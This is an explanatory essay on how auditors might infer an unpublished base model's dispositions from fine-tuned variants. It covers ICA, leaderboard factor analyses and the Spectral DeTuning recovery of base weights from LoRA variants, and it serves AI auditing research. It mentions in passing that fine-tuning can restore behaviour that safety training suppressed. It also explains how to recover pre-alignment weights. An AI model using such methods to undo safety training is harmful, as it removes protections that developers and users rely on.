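# Inferring a Base Model's Dispositions from Its Fine-Tuned Variants

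## What the auditor sees and what the auditor wants to know

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one in stages, and each stage produces a different model. An early model continues whatever text it receives, while later ones answer questions, write code or decline requests. Many developers publish only the later models. An outside auditor, meaning anyone who studies a model without access to the developer's files, may want to know what the unpublished early model was like and whether the published ones contain enough information to work that out.

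### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, the developer trains the network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next one. The result is the base model. It produces a likely continuation of whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the released model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the network learns to imitate example conversations, followed by preference training, where it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which scores the network's own attempts and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A fine-tuned variant of a base model is any model produced by training that base model further.

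The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 family, so an auditor can inspect the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training Olmo 3 Base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, then 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question-answering data ("midtraining"), then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. From the base model, the team made a Think variant that writes out its reasoning before answering, an Instruct variant that answers directly, and a set of RL-Zero variants that went straight to reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens for the family, less than one per cent of the pretraining total.

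### Why an auditor would want the base model

Auditors mostly care about dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a stated class of prompts. It is measured as a rate or a score, such as the share of trials in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim. When a released model shows a low rate of some bad behavior, post-training may have removed the tendency, or may only have suppressed it on the kinds of prompts the developer trained and tested on.

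In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this ambiguity in small networks. They invented a language of short personal profiles with rules attached, such as that anyone named Bob must be a builder. One group of networks saw 40 per cent rule-breaking sentences throughout pretraining. Another saw a share that climbed from 5 to 80 per cent, with the same total exposure. The researchers then fine-tuned every network on rule-keeping sentences alone. When the networks wrote freely, both groups almost never broke the rules, with a negligible difference between them. But when prompts triggered one particular rule, the networks trained on a constant 40 per cent put significantly more probability on endings that broke it. These are toy networks, and the paper leaves open how far the effect carries over to large models. Targeted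 prompts also exposed the difference without any access to the base model, but the researchers knew which rules to probe. An auditor of a real model often doesn't, and access to the base model would help to identify them.

The auditor's other reason for wanting to know the base model's dispositions is to forecast behaviour, since anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and fine-tuning can bring old behaviour back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes an explanation called elasticity, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which treats training as data compression. In this account, the pretraining corpus has far more influence on the network than the alignment data because it is vastly larger, so later fine-tuning tends to move the model's behaviour back towards its pretrained state. The theory also predicts that a model will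 return faster if alignment training has moved it further. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more well-behaved examples did better at first but then deteriorated more quickly when trained on bad ones.

On that account, the base model's rate forecasts where a released model will go under pressure, but only roughly. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model on positive film reviews, reversed the training until the behaviour score returned to its starting value, and then measured how probable the original reviews were under the model. The model still differed from the untouched base model, which gave the reviews an average log-probability of −3.000 per token. The figure was −2.893 after 128 steps of the first training and the reversal, and −2.874 after 1,024 steps and the reversal.

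### Releases without a base model

Microsoft announced Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, in December 2024 and published its weights the following month under a licence that allows anyone to modify them (The Decoder, *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license*, 2024). A base model certainly existed, because *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining on about 10 trillion tokens, midtraining on 250 billion, supervised fine-tuning on about 8 billion, and two rounds of preference training. It also reports that the base model scores higher than the finished one on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because Microsoft trained the finished model to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

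In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on questions about the US population. Phi-4 was the only one with no base version to test, which they attribute to safety concerns. In *Base model*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mrfakename asked whether Microsoft planned to release one. An account marked as Microsoft's replied that safety guidelines made this difficult: "Since it is not post trained, it can say unwanted things." It added that there were no final plans and that the team was trying. When mrfakename asked the same question about the smaller Phi-4-mini, in *base model*, Microsoft answered that it had no plan to release a base model.

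In August 2025 OpenAI released two post-trained, open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* likens the process to the one for o4-mini. The model card mentions no base release. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reports that an outside researcher tried to turn the smaller model back into a base model within two weeks of the models' release.

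Two details of gpt-oss make an auditor's work harder. First, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data and then, in post-training, taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests. If gpt-oss gives no useful answer about a dangerous pathogen, either stage may be the cause. Second, the two sizes have different base models, one with 36 layers and the other with 24, so the auditor can't use one size to explain the other. The auditor can see only one general-purpose variant of each base.

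Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, another company's model of similar size to their own largest one, has no released base either.

### Four things the auditor might be after

"Recovering the base model" can mean any of the following, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another.

- The base weights: the billions of numbers that make up the network when pretraining ends.
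- The base output probabilities: for any opening text, the probability that the base model gives to each possible next token.
- The base model's expressed dispositions: tendencies that an auditor could measure in its own outputs.
- Its latent dispositions: tendencies that pretraining leaves in the model and that may show only after fine-tuning.

Anyone who holds the weights can compute the probabilities, and the probabilities are enough to sample text and measure an expressed disposition. But even complete knowledge of the probabilities does not determine the weights, because reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing any output. A rate measured over a thousand prompts determines far less, since countless sets of probabilities would produce it.

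Expressed dispositions are also hard to measure. Base models do not take turns or follow instructions, so a researcher has to write the start of a text and study how the model completes it. The results depend heavily on the wording, so Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, averaged over eight prompt formats. They wanted to measure the "alignment prior", their term for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character, in their case an AI system. A base model's rate of deception, for example, may change with the character, so it is defined only for a stated class of prompts.

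Latent dispositions require a different sort of test, because the tester has to fine-tune the model and see what happens. In Bruijns and colleagues' experiment, both groups of networks had similar rates of rule-breaking on the rule-triggering prompts at the end of pretraining, but different rates after the same fine-tuning. The groups already had a latent difference that those prompts did not reveal before fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a practical version of this problem for coding skill. Base models' scores did not reliably predict their results after post-training, so the team compared candidates by giving each the same supervised fine-tuning.

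*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence of what such a latent tendency looks like inside a model. The experiments used Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which both have base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers found a direction in the tuned models' internal activity that corresponds to behaving as an assistant, then pushed the base models along it while the models completed sentences about themselves. This moved the completions towards helpful human types. The researchers conclude that the assistant character mostly grows out of personas already present after pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

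People do not quite agree on where the base model ends, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) observes that midtraining has no standard definition and proposes defining it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, with data that often include text formatted as instructions. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare for post-training, and still count the result as a base model. For recent coding models such as GLM-5 and Composer 2, midtraining includes hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic, long-context data. In Phi-4 the mixing starts earlier, in pretraining, where 40 per cent of the tokens are synthetic text, much of it exercises and worked questions. One commenter in the Hugging Face thread doubted for that reason that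 Phi-4 had a "real base model".

Researchers usually count midtraining as part of making the base model, as Ettinger and colleagues do. This convention is workable, but it means that some assistant-like behaviour in a base model may come from text the developer wrote to produce it. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary web text instilled needs a checkpoint from before midtraining.

### What the variants can settle

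A quantity is identifiable if no two different values of it fit the same observations, however much data there is. Suppose that an auditor tests three variants of one unpublished base model and sees some behaviour in 30, 34 and 32 per cent of trials. Let *b* be the base model's rate and *s* the shared shift, meaning the part of the post-training change that is the same in every variant the auditor can see. Let *e* be whatever is peculiar to a single variant. Then for each variant

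observed rate = *b* + *s* + *e*.

The three observed rates, 30, 34 and 32, have an average of 32. A base rate of 60 with a shared shift of −28 gives that average, and so does a base rate of 32 with no shared shift. With individual differences of −2, +2 and 0, both hypotheses fit the observations equally well. More trials per variant would make each rate more precise, and more variants with the same shift would make the average more precise, but neither would distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict the same average. The auditor can identify the gaps between variants and the sum of the base rate and the shared shift, *b* + *s*, but not the base rate itself. An auditor who averages the variants and reports 32 as the base rate has assumed that the shared shift is zero.

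That would be a poor assumption about most real releases. Developers have good reason to give all their variants much the same safety training, which makes the shared shift largest for the behaviours an auditor worries about. A helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, would reveal part of that shift, but it would still contain whatever changes the instruction training made.

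Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the auditor could not simply measure the shift on another model whose base is public and subtract it. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in what it said about AI, put all four through identical post-training, and recorded how often each chose the misaligned one of two actions in written scenarios.

| Pretraining data | Base model (%) | After post-training (%) | Change (points) |
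|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | −9.8 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | −0.1 |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 50.8 | 26.9 | −23.9 |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9.2 | 13.2 | +4.0 |

The same procedure moved one model down by 24 points and another up by 4. For the model trained with extra documents on misaligned AI, correcting the final rate by the shift seen in the ordinary model gives an estimate of 36.7 per cent for the base, but the true figure is 50.8. The ranking also changed, and the base model with the highest rate ended with the second lowest. The study has one training run per condition, and the prompts for base and post-trained models differed slightly, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. However, the reported variation between prompts is too small to explain the reversal.

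Some methods use the variants' weights instead of rates, so they depend on how the developer made the variants. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by keeping each chosen weight matrix *W* fixed and adding a low-rank matrix *BA* to it, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. With *r* = 16, the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 131,000 numbers to describe, compared with 16.8 million for the matrix itself. If several variants each differ from a common starting point in this restricted way, an auditor may be able to recover that starting point from their weights.

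The common starting point of a set of variants is the last checkpoint they all share, which may not be the base model. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compares two LoRA variants, one fine-tuned on general helpfulness data and one on code. Both started from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained further on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. An auditor who reconstructed their starting point perfectly would recover that copy, and might attribute to Meta's pretraining a concern for animals that someone else added later. OpenAI describes its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content against a written policy, as built on top of gpt-oss. Comparing them with gpt-oss can at best recover gpt-oss itself, which is already post-trained.

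Working back from several variants to a common origin resembles source separation, which estimates unseen components from several observed mixtures of them, as when a program recovers individual voices from several microphones in one room. Such methods need some assumption about how the components relate. The convenient one here is the independence assumption, that the changes made by fine-tuning are unrelated to the base model and to one another. Developers routinely break it. Abdin and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's models to find faults, spent two weeks on Phi-4 and found several risky behaviours, which further rounds of safety training then addressed, so the changes depended on the model's faults. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, nobody adapted the training to the model, but the changes still depended on the base. The model that started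 worst moved down the most, and the one that started best moved up.

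## Separating sources in tables of model scores

An auditor who tests many fine-tuned variants gets a table with one row per variant and one column per test. Every score mixes what pretraining left in the model with what later training changed. Source separation methods are designed to split mixtures into their parts. The best understood of them is independent component analysis (ICA), and the theorems about when it works show that a table of scores can reveal differences between base models but not the base model that all the variants share.

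### How independent component analysis works

ICA in its basic, linear form assumes that

x = A**s**,

where x is the list of scores for one variant, **s** is a list of unseen sources, and A is a "mixing matrix" of numbers that fix how strongly each source affects each score. A is the same for every variant. The auditor has only x and wants both A and **s**.

Suppose a company makes many variants of one base model and decides at random whether each gets two extra sets of training conversations. In one set the assistant flatters the user, and in the other it yields whenever the user objects. An auditor who knows nothing about these sets measures how often each variant flatters and how often it yields.

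| Sets included | Flattery, yielding (%) | After centring | After whitening | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48, 38 | 8, 8 | 1.41, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Flattery only | 44, 26 | 4, −4 | 0, 1.41 | 1, −1 |
| Yielding only | 36, 34 | −4, 4 | 0, −1.41 | −1, 1 |
| Neither | 32, 22 | −8, −8 | −1.41, 0 | −1, −1 |

Centring subtracts each column's average, here 40 and 30. Whitening then combines and rescales the columns so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Here the new columns are the sum of the two centred scores divided by 11.3 and their difference divided by 5.7. The auditor then only needs to find the rotation that turns these columns into the sources. Correlations can't identify that rotation, because the whitened columns stay uncorrelated under any rotation.

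ICA finds the rotation by turning the axes until the values along them look as unlike a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) as possible. This works because a sum of independent quantities usually looks more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. One way to measure how Gaussian the values are is to average their fourth powers, which gives 3 for a Gaussian with a variance of one. The average is 2 along the whitened axes in the table. Turning the axes by 45 degrees lowers it to 1, the minimum possible, and puts each variant at plus or minus 1 on each axis, depending on which sets it received.

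Comon proved in 1994 that the answer is essentially unique if the mixing is linear and invertible, the sources are independent of one another, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the result back to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s, and give a short proof for sources with smooth distributions. With two sources it goes like this. Suppose that rotating the true sources by some angle θ also gave two independent quantities. The log density of independent quantities is a sum of separate terms, one for each, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. For the rotated sources that derivative is

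sin θ cos θ × (f₁″(s₁) − f₂″(s₂)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the log densities of the true sources. This is zero if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise f₁″ and f₂″ have to agree at every pair of values, so both must be constant, and only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative. The wrong rotation can therefore pass for the right one only if both sources are Gaussian.

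Even when the theorem applies, it leaves the order, scale and sign of the sources undetermined. The auditor in the example would learn that the variants differ in two independent ways and could sort them into groups accordingly. But the auditor could not tell from the scores which group had received the flattering conversations, or how many conversations there were.

### Curved mixing and side information

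Linear mixing is a doubtful assumption for rates, because training that adds 12 points to a rate of 30 per cent can't add 12 points to a rate of 95 per cent. If the auditor allows any smooth, invertible mixing instead, the guarantee no longer holds. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem then has infinitely many solutions, extending a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

To carry out the construction on a table of scores, the auditor replaces each variant's yielding rate with its percentile among all variants with the same flattery rate. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every flattery rate, so they are independent of it. The flattery rate and the percentile are therefore a valid pair of "independent components", whatever produced the data. The auditor could also start from the sum of the two rates, or any other smooth combination of them, and find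 another such pair. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear method can stretch any component into any distribution.

One remedy is to restrict the curve, for example by assuming that the mixing is linear up to a separate bend in each score. A more general remedy is side information. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that the analyst also observes some variable *u* for every row. For an auditor, *u* could be the training recipe of each variant. Their theorem has several conditions:

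- The mixing is smooth and invertible, and the same for every recipe.
- Each source depends on the recipe, but among variants with the same recipe the sources are independent of one another.
- For *n* sources there are at least 2*n* + 1 recipes, and these change the sources' distributions in sufficiently different ways.

With unlimited data, the analyst can then recover each source up to a reshaping of its scale. In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and recipes from pairs with shuffled recipes. To succeed, the classifier must learn how the recipe affects each source.

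The proof sketch in the 2023 review shows why this works in a simpler case. The log density of the scores contains a complicated term for how the mixing stretches space. That term is the same under every recipe, so subtracting the log density under one recipe from the log density under another removes it. Each additional recipe gives another equation that involves only the sources, and with enough equations the analyst can solve for them.

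The condition on recipes is the hard one to meet, as Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner acknowledge. Two sources require five suitably different recipes and three sources require seven, with enough variants of each recipe to estimate a whole distribution. The condition always fails if the recipe affects each source's distribution in only one simple way, such as by moving the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. The sources then come out linearly mixed, and the analyst needs ordinary ICA and its assumptions to separate them. A published recipe also has to record whatever changed the sources' distributions. Much of what Microsoft published about Phi-4's recipe is token counts for each stage, which don't describe the content of the data.

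### Why the shared base model drops out

Suppose the auditor meets all of these conditions. The method recovers the ways in which the variants differ, and the base model isn't one of them. Write b for the base model's scores on the tests, so that variant *i* has the scores x*ᵢ* = b + A**s***ᵢ*. The average over all variants is b + A**s̄**, where **s̄** is the average of the sources. Centring subtracts it:

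x*ᵢ* − (b + A**s̄**) = A(**s***ᵢ* − **s̄**).

The first step, subtracting the averages, removes the base model's contribution before any of the theorems apply. The auditor can keep the averages, which were 40 and 30 in the example, but each is the base rate plus the average effect of post-training, with no way to separate the two. ICA papers usually set the average of every source to zero. This is harmless when separating voices in a room, but here it means assuming that the shared shift is zero.

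Knowing the recipes doesn't change this, since a step that every recipe includes doesn't vary between variants. Outsiders' variants of a released model such as Phi-4 don't help either, because the last checkpoint they share is already post-trained.

There is a partial exception when the tests outnumber the sources, because some combinations of scores may then be the same in every variant. If the auditor has good reason to think that post-training as a whole doesn't change such a combination, they can infer that it has the same value in the base model. But the table can only show that the combination doesn't respond to the differences between variants. Safety training that all of them received could have changed it by any amount.

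An auditor can learn more from variants of several base models than from variants of one, because the base then varies too. Suppose three base models show some fault in 20, 40 and 60 per cent of trials, and post-training lowers each rate by 10 points. The variants then score 10, 30 and 50, and the 20-point gaps between them match those between the bases. The auditor still can't determine the base models' actual rates without knowing the size of the shared shift.

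### When developers correct what they see

The gaps were correct only because the amount of correction was unrelated to the base. A developer who measures a fault rate of 60 per cent will usually work harder to reduce it than one who measures 20. If each developer stops at the same acceptable rate, the table will show similar rates for the fine-tuned models even though their bases differ.

| Base model | Base rate (%) | Equal correction | Resulting variant (%) | Correction fitted to the fault | Resulting variant (%) |
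|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| B | 40 | −10 | 30 | −30 | 10 |
| C | 60 | −10 | 50 | −50 | 10 |

With fitted corrections, every variant scores 10, which hides any difference between the bases. Three base models that started at 10 and needed no correction would have produced the same column. Whitening can't help, because a column with no variance can't be rescaled to a variance of one. More variants made in the same way would also score 10.

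Milder cases are more misleading because the output looks reasonable. If developers remove half of whatever fault they find, the variants score 10, 20 and 30. The bases are still ranked correctly, but an auditor who assumes independence will report gaps of 10 points instead of the true 20.

Tice and colleagues' four models come close to this milder case, although all four had identical post-training. The correlation between a model's base rate and its change during post-training is −0.89. This comes from only four models, and measurement error in the base rate tends to make such a correlation more negative. But the base rates ranged over almost 42 points and the final rates over less than 22, so post-training removed about half of the spread.

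Side information could help here in principle. The 2018 theorem allows the sources to be related overall if they are unrelated among variants with the same recipe. For example, developers might choose a light, medium or heavy package of safety training based on the fault. The auditor could account for that choice if there were enough packages, many base models received each one, and the remaining differences between those models were unrelated to how strongly the package worked. In the table above, each base has its own correction, so even an auditor who knew the corrections would have no bases with the same correction to compare.

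A base model's tendency to flatter and training against flattery are also hard to separate because they affect the same test scores. If the ratio of their effects is the same on every test, their columns in the mixing matrix are multiples of each other. The matrix then has no inverse, and the data depend only on the sum of the two sources, even if the sources are independent. To separate them, the auditor needs a test on which that ratio differs, like the rule-triggering prompts in Bruijns and colleagues' experiment.

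### Leaderboards as data

Researchers have looked for hidden factors in model scores since at least 2023. That year, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, one of which it called comprehension. Factor analysis is older than ICA and related to it, but leaves the rotation of the factors open because it assumes they are Gaussian. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the factor model's fit fell below the usual threshold in social science, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. It adds that a later attempt with far more language models could not reach an acceptable fit with preset capabilities. The number of factors also depends on the table of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded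 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one general factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

None of these analyses set out to recover a base model. The nearest thing to an application of ICA to the problem is by Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table run by Hugging Face, whose updates stopped in 2025 according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It held scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks:

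- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as length limits
- BBH, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks
- MATH Level 5, hard mathematics problems
- GPQA, advanced science questions
- MUSR, problems that take several steps of reasoning
- MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning across many subjects

The leaderboard has a column for each entry's base model, but the model named there is often itself a fine-tuned variant. So Jin and colleagues wrote a program that looked for clues in the entry's name, then in its architecture and size, and left the base unidentified when the clues were weak. This left 3,360 models with a known base.

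The base model clearly affects the pattern of its variants' scores in such a table. For each of the eight most common bases, Jin and colleagues found the three directions in which its variants' scores varied most. These directions were nearly the same for five of the bases (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). The directions for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed substantially from those of the five. The team also hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and predicted them from either other variants of that base or the whole leaderboard. The smaller, base-specific table gave a lower average error in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmarks they tested.

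Other sources of variation in the scores are larger than the trace, though. *AI Cartography* (2026) divided up the variance in the scores of over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. Depending on the statistical model, architecture, which is an imperfect stand-in for the base, accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of the variance, and the contributor who submitted the model accounted for 8 to 9 per cent. Differences between benchmarks accounted for more than 40 per cent.

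### What Jin and colleagues did with the base

Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common cause that affects every capability and would otherwise confound the analysis. They ran ICA separately on the variants of each base to remove everything that pretraining contributed and study what remained. The base is constant within each group, so centring removes its effect.

They next used the differences between groups. They assumed that a few capabilities underlie the benchmark scores, that the same matrix H converts scores into capabilities for every base, and that the capabilities influence one another in a fixed order, though the strength of each influence may vary by base. If so, the matrix M*ₖ* that ICA finds for base *k* must equal B*ₖ*H, where B*ₖ* holds the strengths for that base and has zeros on one side of its diagonal because influence runs only one way. ICA does not determine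 the order of the rows, so their algorithm tries every ordering and keeps the one that fits best. The known identity of the base is the side information that helps the team recover H and the strengths.

They found three capabilities. The first corresponds to scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, and they interpret it as general ability. The second, instruction-following, corresponds to IFEval, and the third, mathematics, almost entirely to MATH. General ability influences instruction-following, which in turn influences mathematics. The method gives each set of sources an "inexactness" score, which would be zero if the sources were perfectly independent. The highest score among the four base models in the final analysis was 0.04.

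That figure looks better than it should, because the team chose the base models partly by it. Five base models had similar directions, and leaving out Qwen2-7B gave the lowest score. When the team removed variants that did worse than their own base model, arguably leaving a fairer sample of competent fine-tuning, the scores rose to between 0.05 and 0.13. The close match between capabilities and benchmarks also comes partly from the team's choices. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023), which supplies the underlying theory, proves that an analyst who knows the true order of influence and the noise may still recover a capability only as a mixture with others that influence it. Jin and colleagues used the freedom this leaves to pick, for each capability, the mixture that agreed best with a single benchmark.

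The first capability is the least secure. Adding two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, changed it from general ability into a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. The link from instruction-following to mathematics remained. Outside the four chosen bases, the formula linking general ability to BBH worked well for Llama-2-7B, but for Qwen2.5-0.5B it predicted worse than guessing the average.

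### A check against known base models

Llama, Qwen and Gemma all have public base versions, so the same paper's data can be used to check how much an auditor could have inferred about a base model. To test their interpretation of the second capability, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on GPT-4's answers to IFEval's prompts. The scores below are percentages.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
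|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 53 | 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 41 | 40 |

On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning changed no model's score by more than a point, so anyone who saw only the fine-tuned versions could infer the base scores almost exactly. On IFEval, they could not. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B started 21 points apart and finished level, while Gemma-2-9B went from second-lowest to highest. This is close to the example in which every variant scores 10, except that nobody tailored the training to each model. Since the training prompts came from IFEval itself, the scores after training probably overstate how well the models follow instructions in general.

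The experiment also only partly supports the link between instruction-following and mathematics. After the same training, MATH scores rose from 23 to 28 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29 to 32 for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 5 for Llama-3-8B and fell from 13 to 12 for Gemma-2-9B. Jin and colleagues' fitted link is about twice as strong in the Qwen models as in the Llama ones, which is consistent with the difference between those two families here.

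Subtracting a shift measured on other models also fails here, as it did for Tice and colleagues' models. Jin and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for pretraining compute, fine-tuning raises IFEval scores by an average of 13.9 points and lowers MMLU-Pro scores by 4.4. In their data, instruction-tuned versions of the four models above have average IFEval scores of 53, 61, 82 and 57 per cent. Subtracting 13.9 gives estimates of 39, 47, 68 and 43 for the base models, which actually score 12, 33, 36 and 16. The estimates are all 14 to 32 points too high.

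Jin and colleagues warn against reading much into their averages, which represent true effects only if people fine-tune every base model in the same mixture of ways. They consider this condition hard to defend. A hobbyist who wants a good mathematics model may well choose Qwen because it responds well to mathematics training. This is the independence assumption again, which developers can also violate by choosing training to suit the base model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by treating a base model and its instruction-tuned version as members of different families, on the grounds that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict from one family to another.

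### From capabilities to dispositions

All of this concerns capabilities, and a capability score is the share of questions that a model gets right. A model can know enough to correct a user's mistake but rarely do so, so the score doesn't measure a disposition. The benchmark that comes closest is TruthfulQA, which was in the older version of the leaderboard and tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. When Jin and colleagues ran their method on that version, the first factor corresponded to TruthfulQA. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from the same set of benchmarks and also found a factor, which it calls misconception resistance, dominated by TruthfulQA. But a model may fail a TruthfulQA question because it doesn't know the answer or because it tends to repeat what people commonly write, and the score doesn't distinguish the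 two.

Of the six newer benchmarks, IFEval seems closest to measuring a disposition, because it largely tests whether a model does what the prompt asks in the form requested. Fine-tuning also obscured the base models' contribution to scores most on IFEval. Jin and colleagues found that scores on BBH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA track pretraining compute more closely than scores on the other three do, and suggest this is because they mostly test knowledge, which fine-tuning hardly changes. Developers aim much of their post-training at dispositions, so an auditor should expect scores for flattery or deception to behave more like IFEval scores than MMLU-Pro scores.

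Someone applying the method to dispositions would first have to build the table, with several tests for each tendency, the same class of prompts for every model, and a great many variants. Each of the four base models in Jin and colleagues' main analysis had more than 150. Some of the bases would have to be public, so that the auditor could check the inferred differences against real ones. The tests would also have to produce scores that vary between models. If safety training has pushed every variant's rate of some bad behaviour close to zero, the scores for that behaviour hold little information.

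Even then, the result would be a set of differences between base models, and its accuracy would depend on how the developers chose their training. Researchers who train the variants themselves can remove that dependence by giving every base the same recipes, as in experiments that swap instruction data between two models, but an auditor of finished products can't. If the developers also publish the weights, though, the auditor has billions of numbers per variant instead of six, which makes recovery from LoRA variants worth trying.

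## Recovering base weights from several low-rank fine-tunes

If a developer releases several LoRA variants of one hidden model, an auditor may be able to recover that model's weights almost exactly. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) did this for two image models and a language model in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. They aimed to recover the exact weights, whereas earlier attacks on alignment training tried to restore abilities that the training had suppressed. Their method doesn't require running the model.

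### Separating a common matrix from small changes

Developers can add LoRA's low-rank matrix *BA* to the original weights before release, so that the published file contains only the sum. For one weight matrix, variant *i* is then

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ,

where W is the original matrix and Mᵢ is the change, with rank at most *r*. A matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* pieces, each of them a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The auditor sees only the sums Wᵢ and wants W.

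The obvious estimate is a plain average of the variants. This equals W plus the average of the changes, so it is right only if the changes cancel out, and nothing in training makes them do so. Horwitz and colleagues' method, Spectral DeTuning, uses the average as a first guess and then alternates between two steps:

1. Subtract the current guess from each variant and keep the *r* largest pieces of what remains. These are the estimate of that variant's change. The singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits any matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, supplies them.
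2. Subtract each estimated change from its variant and average the results. This average is the new guess at W.

A small example shows why this can work. Write eᵢeⱼᵀ for the matrix with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* and zeros everywhere else, and suppose three variants have the changes M₁ = e₁e₁ᵀ, M₂ = e₂e₂ᵀ and M₃ = e₃e₃ᵀ. The plain average is too high by 1/3 in each of the first three places on the diagonal. Subtracting it from the first variant leaves 2/3 in the first place and −1/3 in the other two. Step 1 keeps the largest piece, so it estimates the first change as 2/3 when it is really 1. That leaves an excess of 1/3 in the first variant, and averaging over the three variants reduces it to 1/9. The next round reduces it to 1/27, and after 20 rounds the error is below a billionth.

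Each step finds the best answer given the other step's result, so the fit never gets worse. The method can still stall far from the right answer, especially at high ranks. Horwitz and colleagues begin with changes of rank one and double the permitted rank whenever progress stops. On Stable Diffusion, an image generator, this let them recover 98 per cent of layers to very high precision, up from 40 per cent.

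### When the answer is unique

A perfect fit is worth little if a wrong base fits equally well, and with only two variants one does. Take M₁ and M₂ from the example and suppose that the auditor proposes W + e₁e₂ᵀ as the base. The remaining changes would be

W₁ − (W + e₁e₂ᵀ) = e₁e₁ᵀ − e₁e₂ᵀ = e₁(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ

W₂ − (W + e₁e₂ᵀ) = e₂e₂ᵀ − e₁e₂ᵀ = (e₂ − e₁)e₂ᵀ.

Both are a column times a row, so they have rank one, like the true changes. Any multiple of e₁e₂ᵀ would also work, so there are infinitely many wrong bases. The third variant rules them out because e₃e₃ᵀ − e₁e₂ᵀ has rank two.

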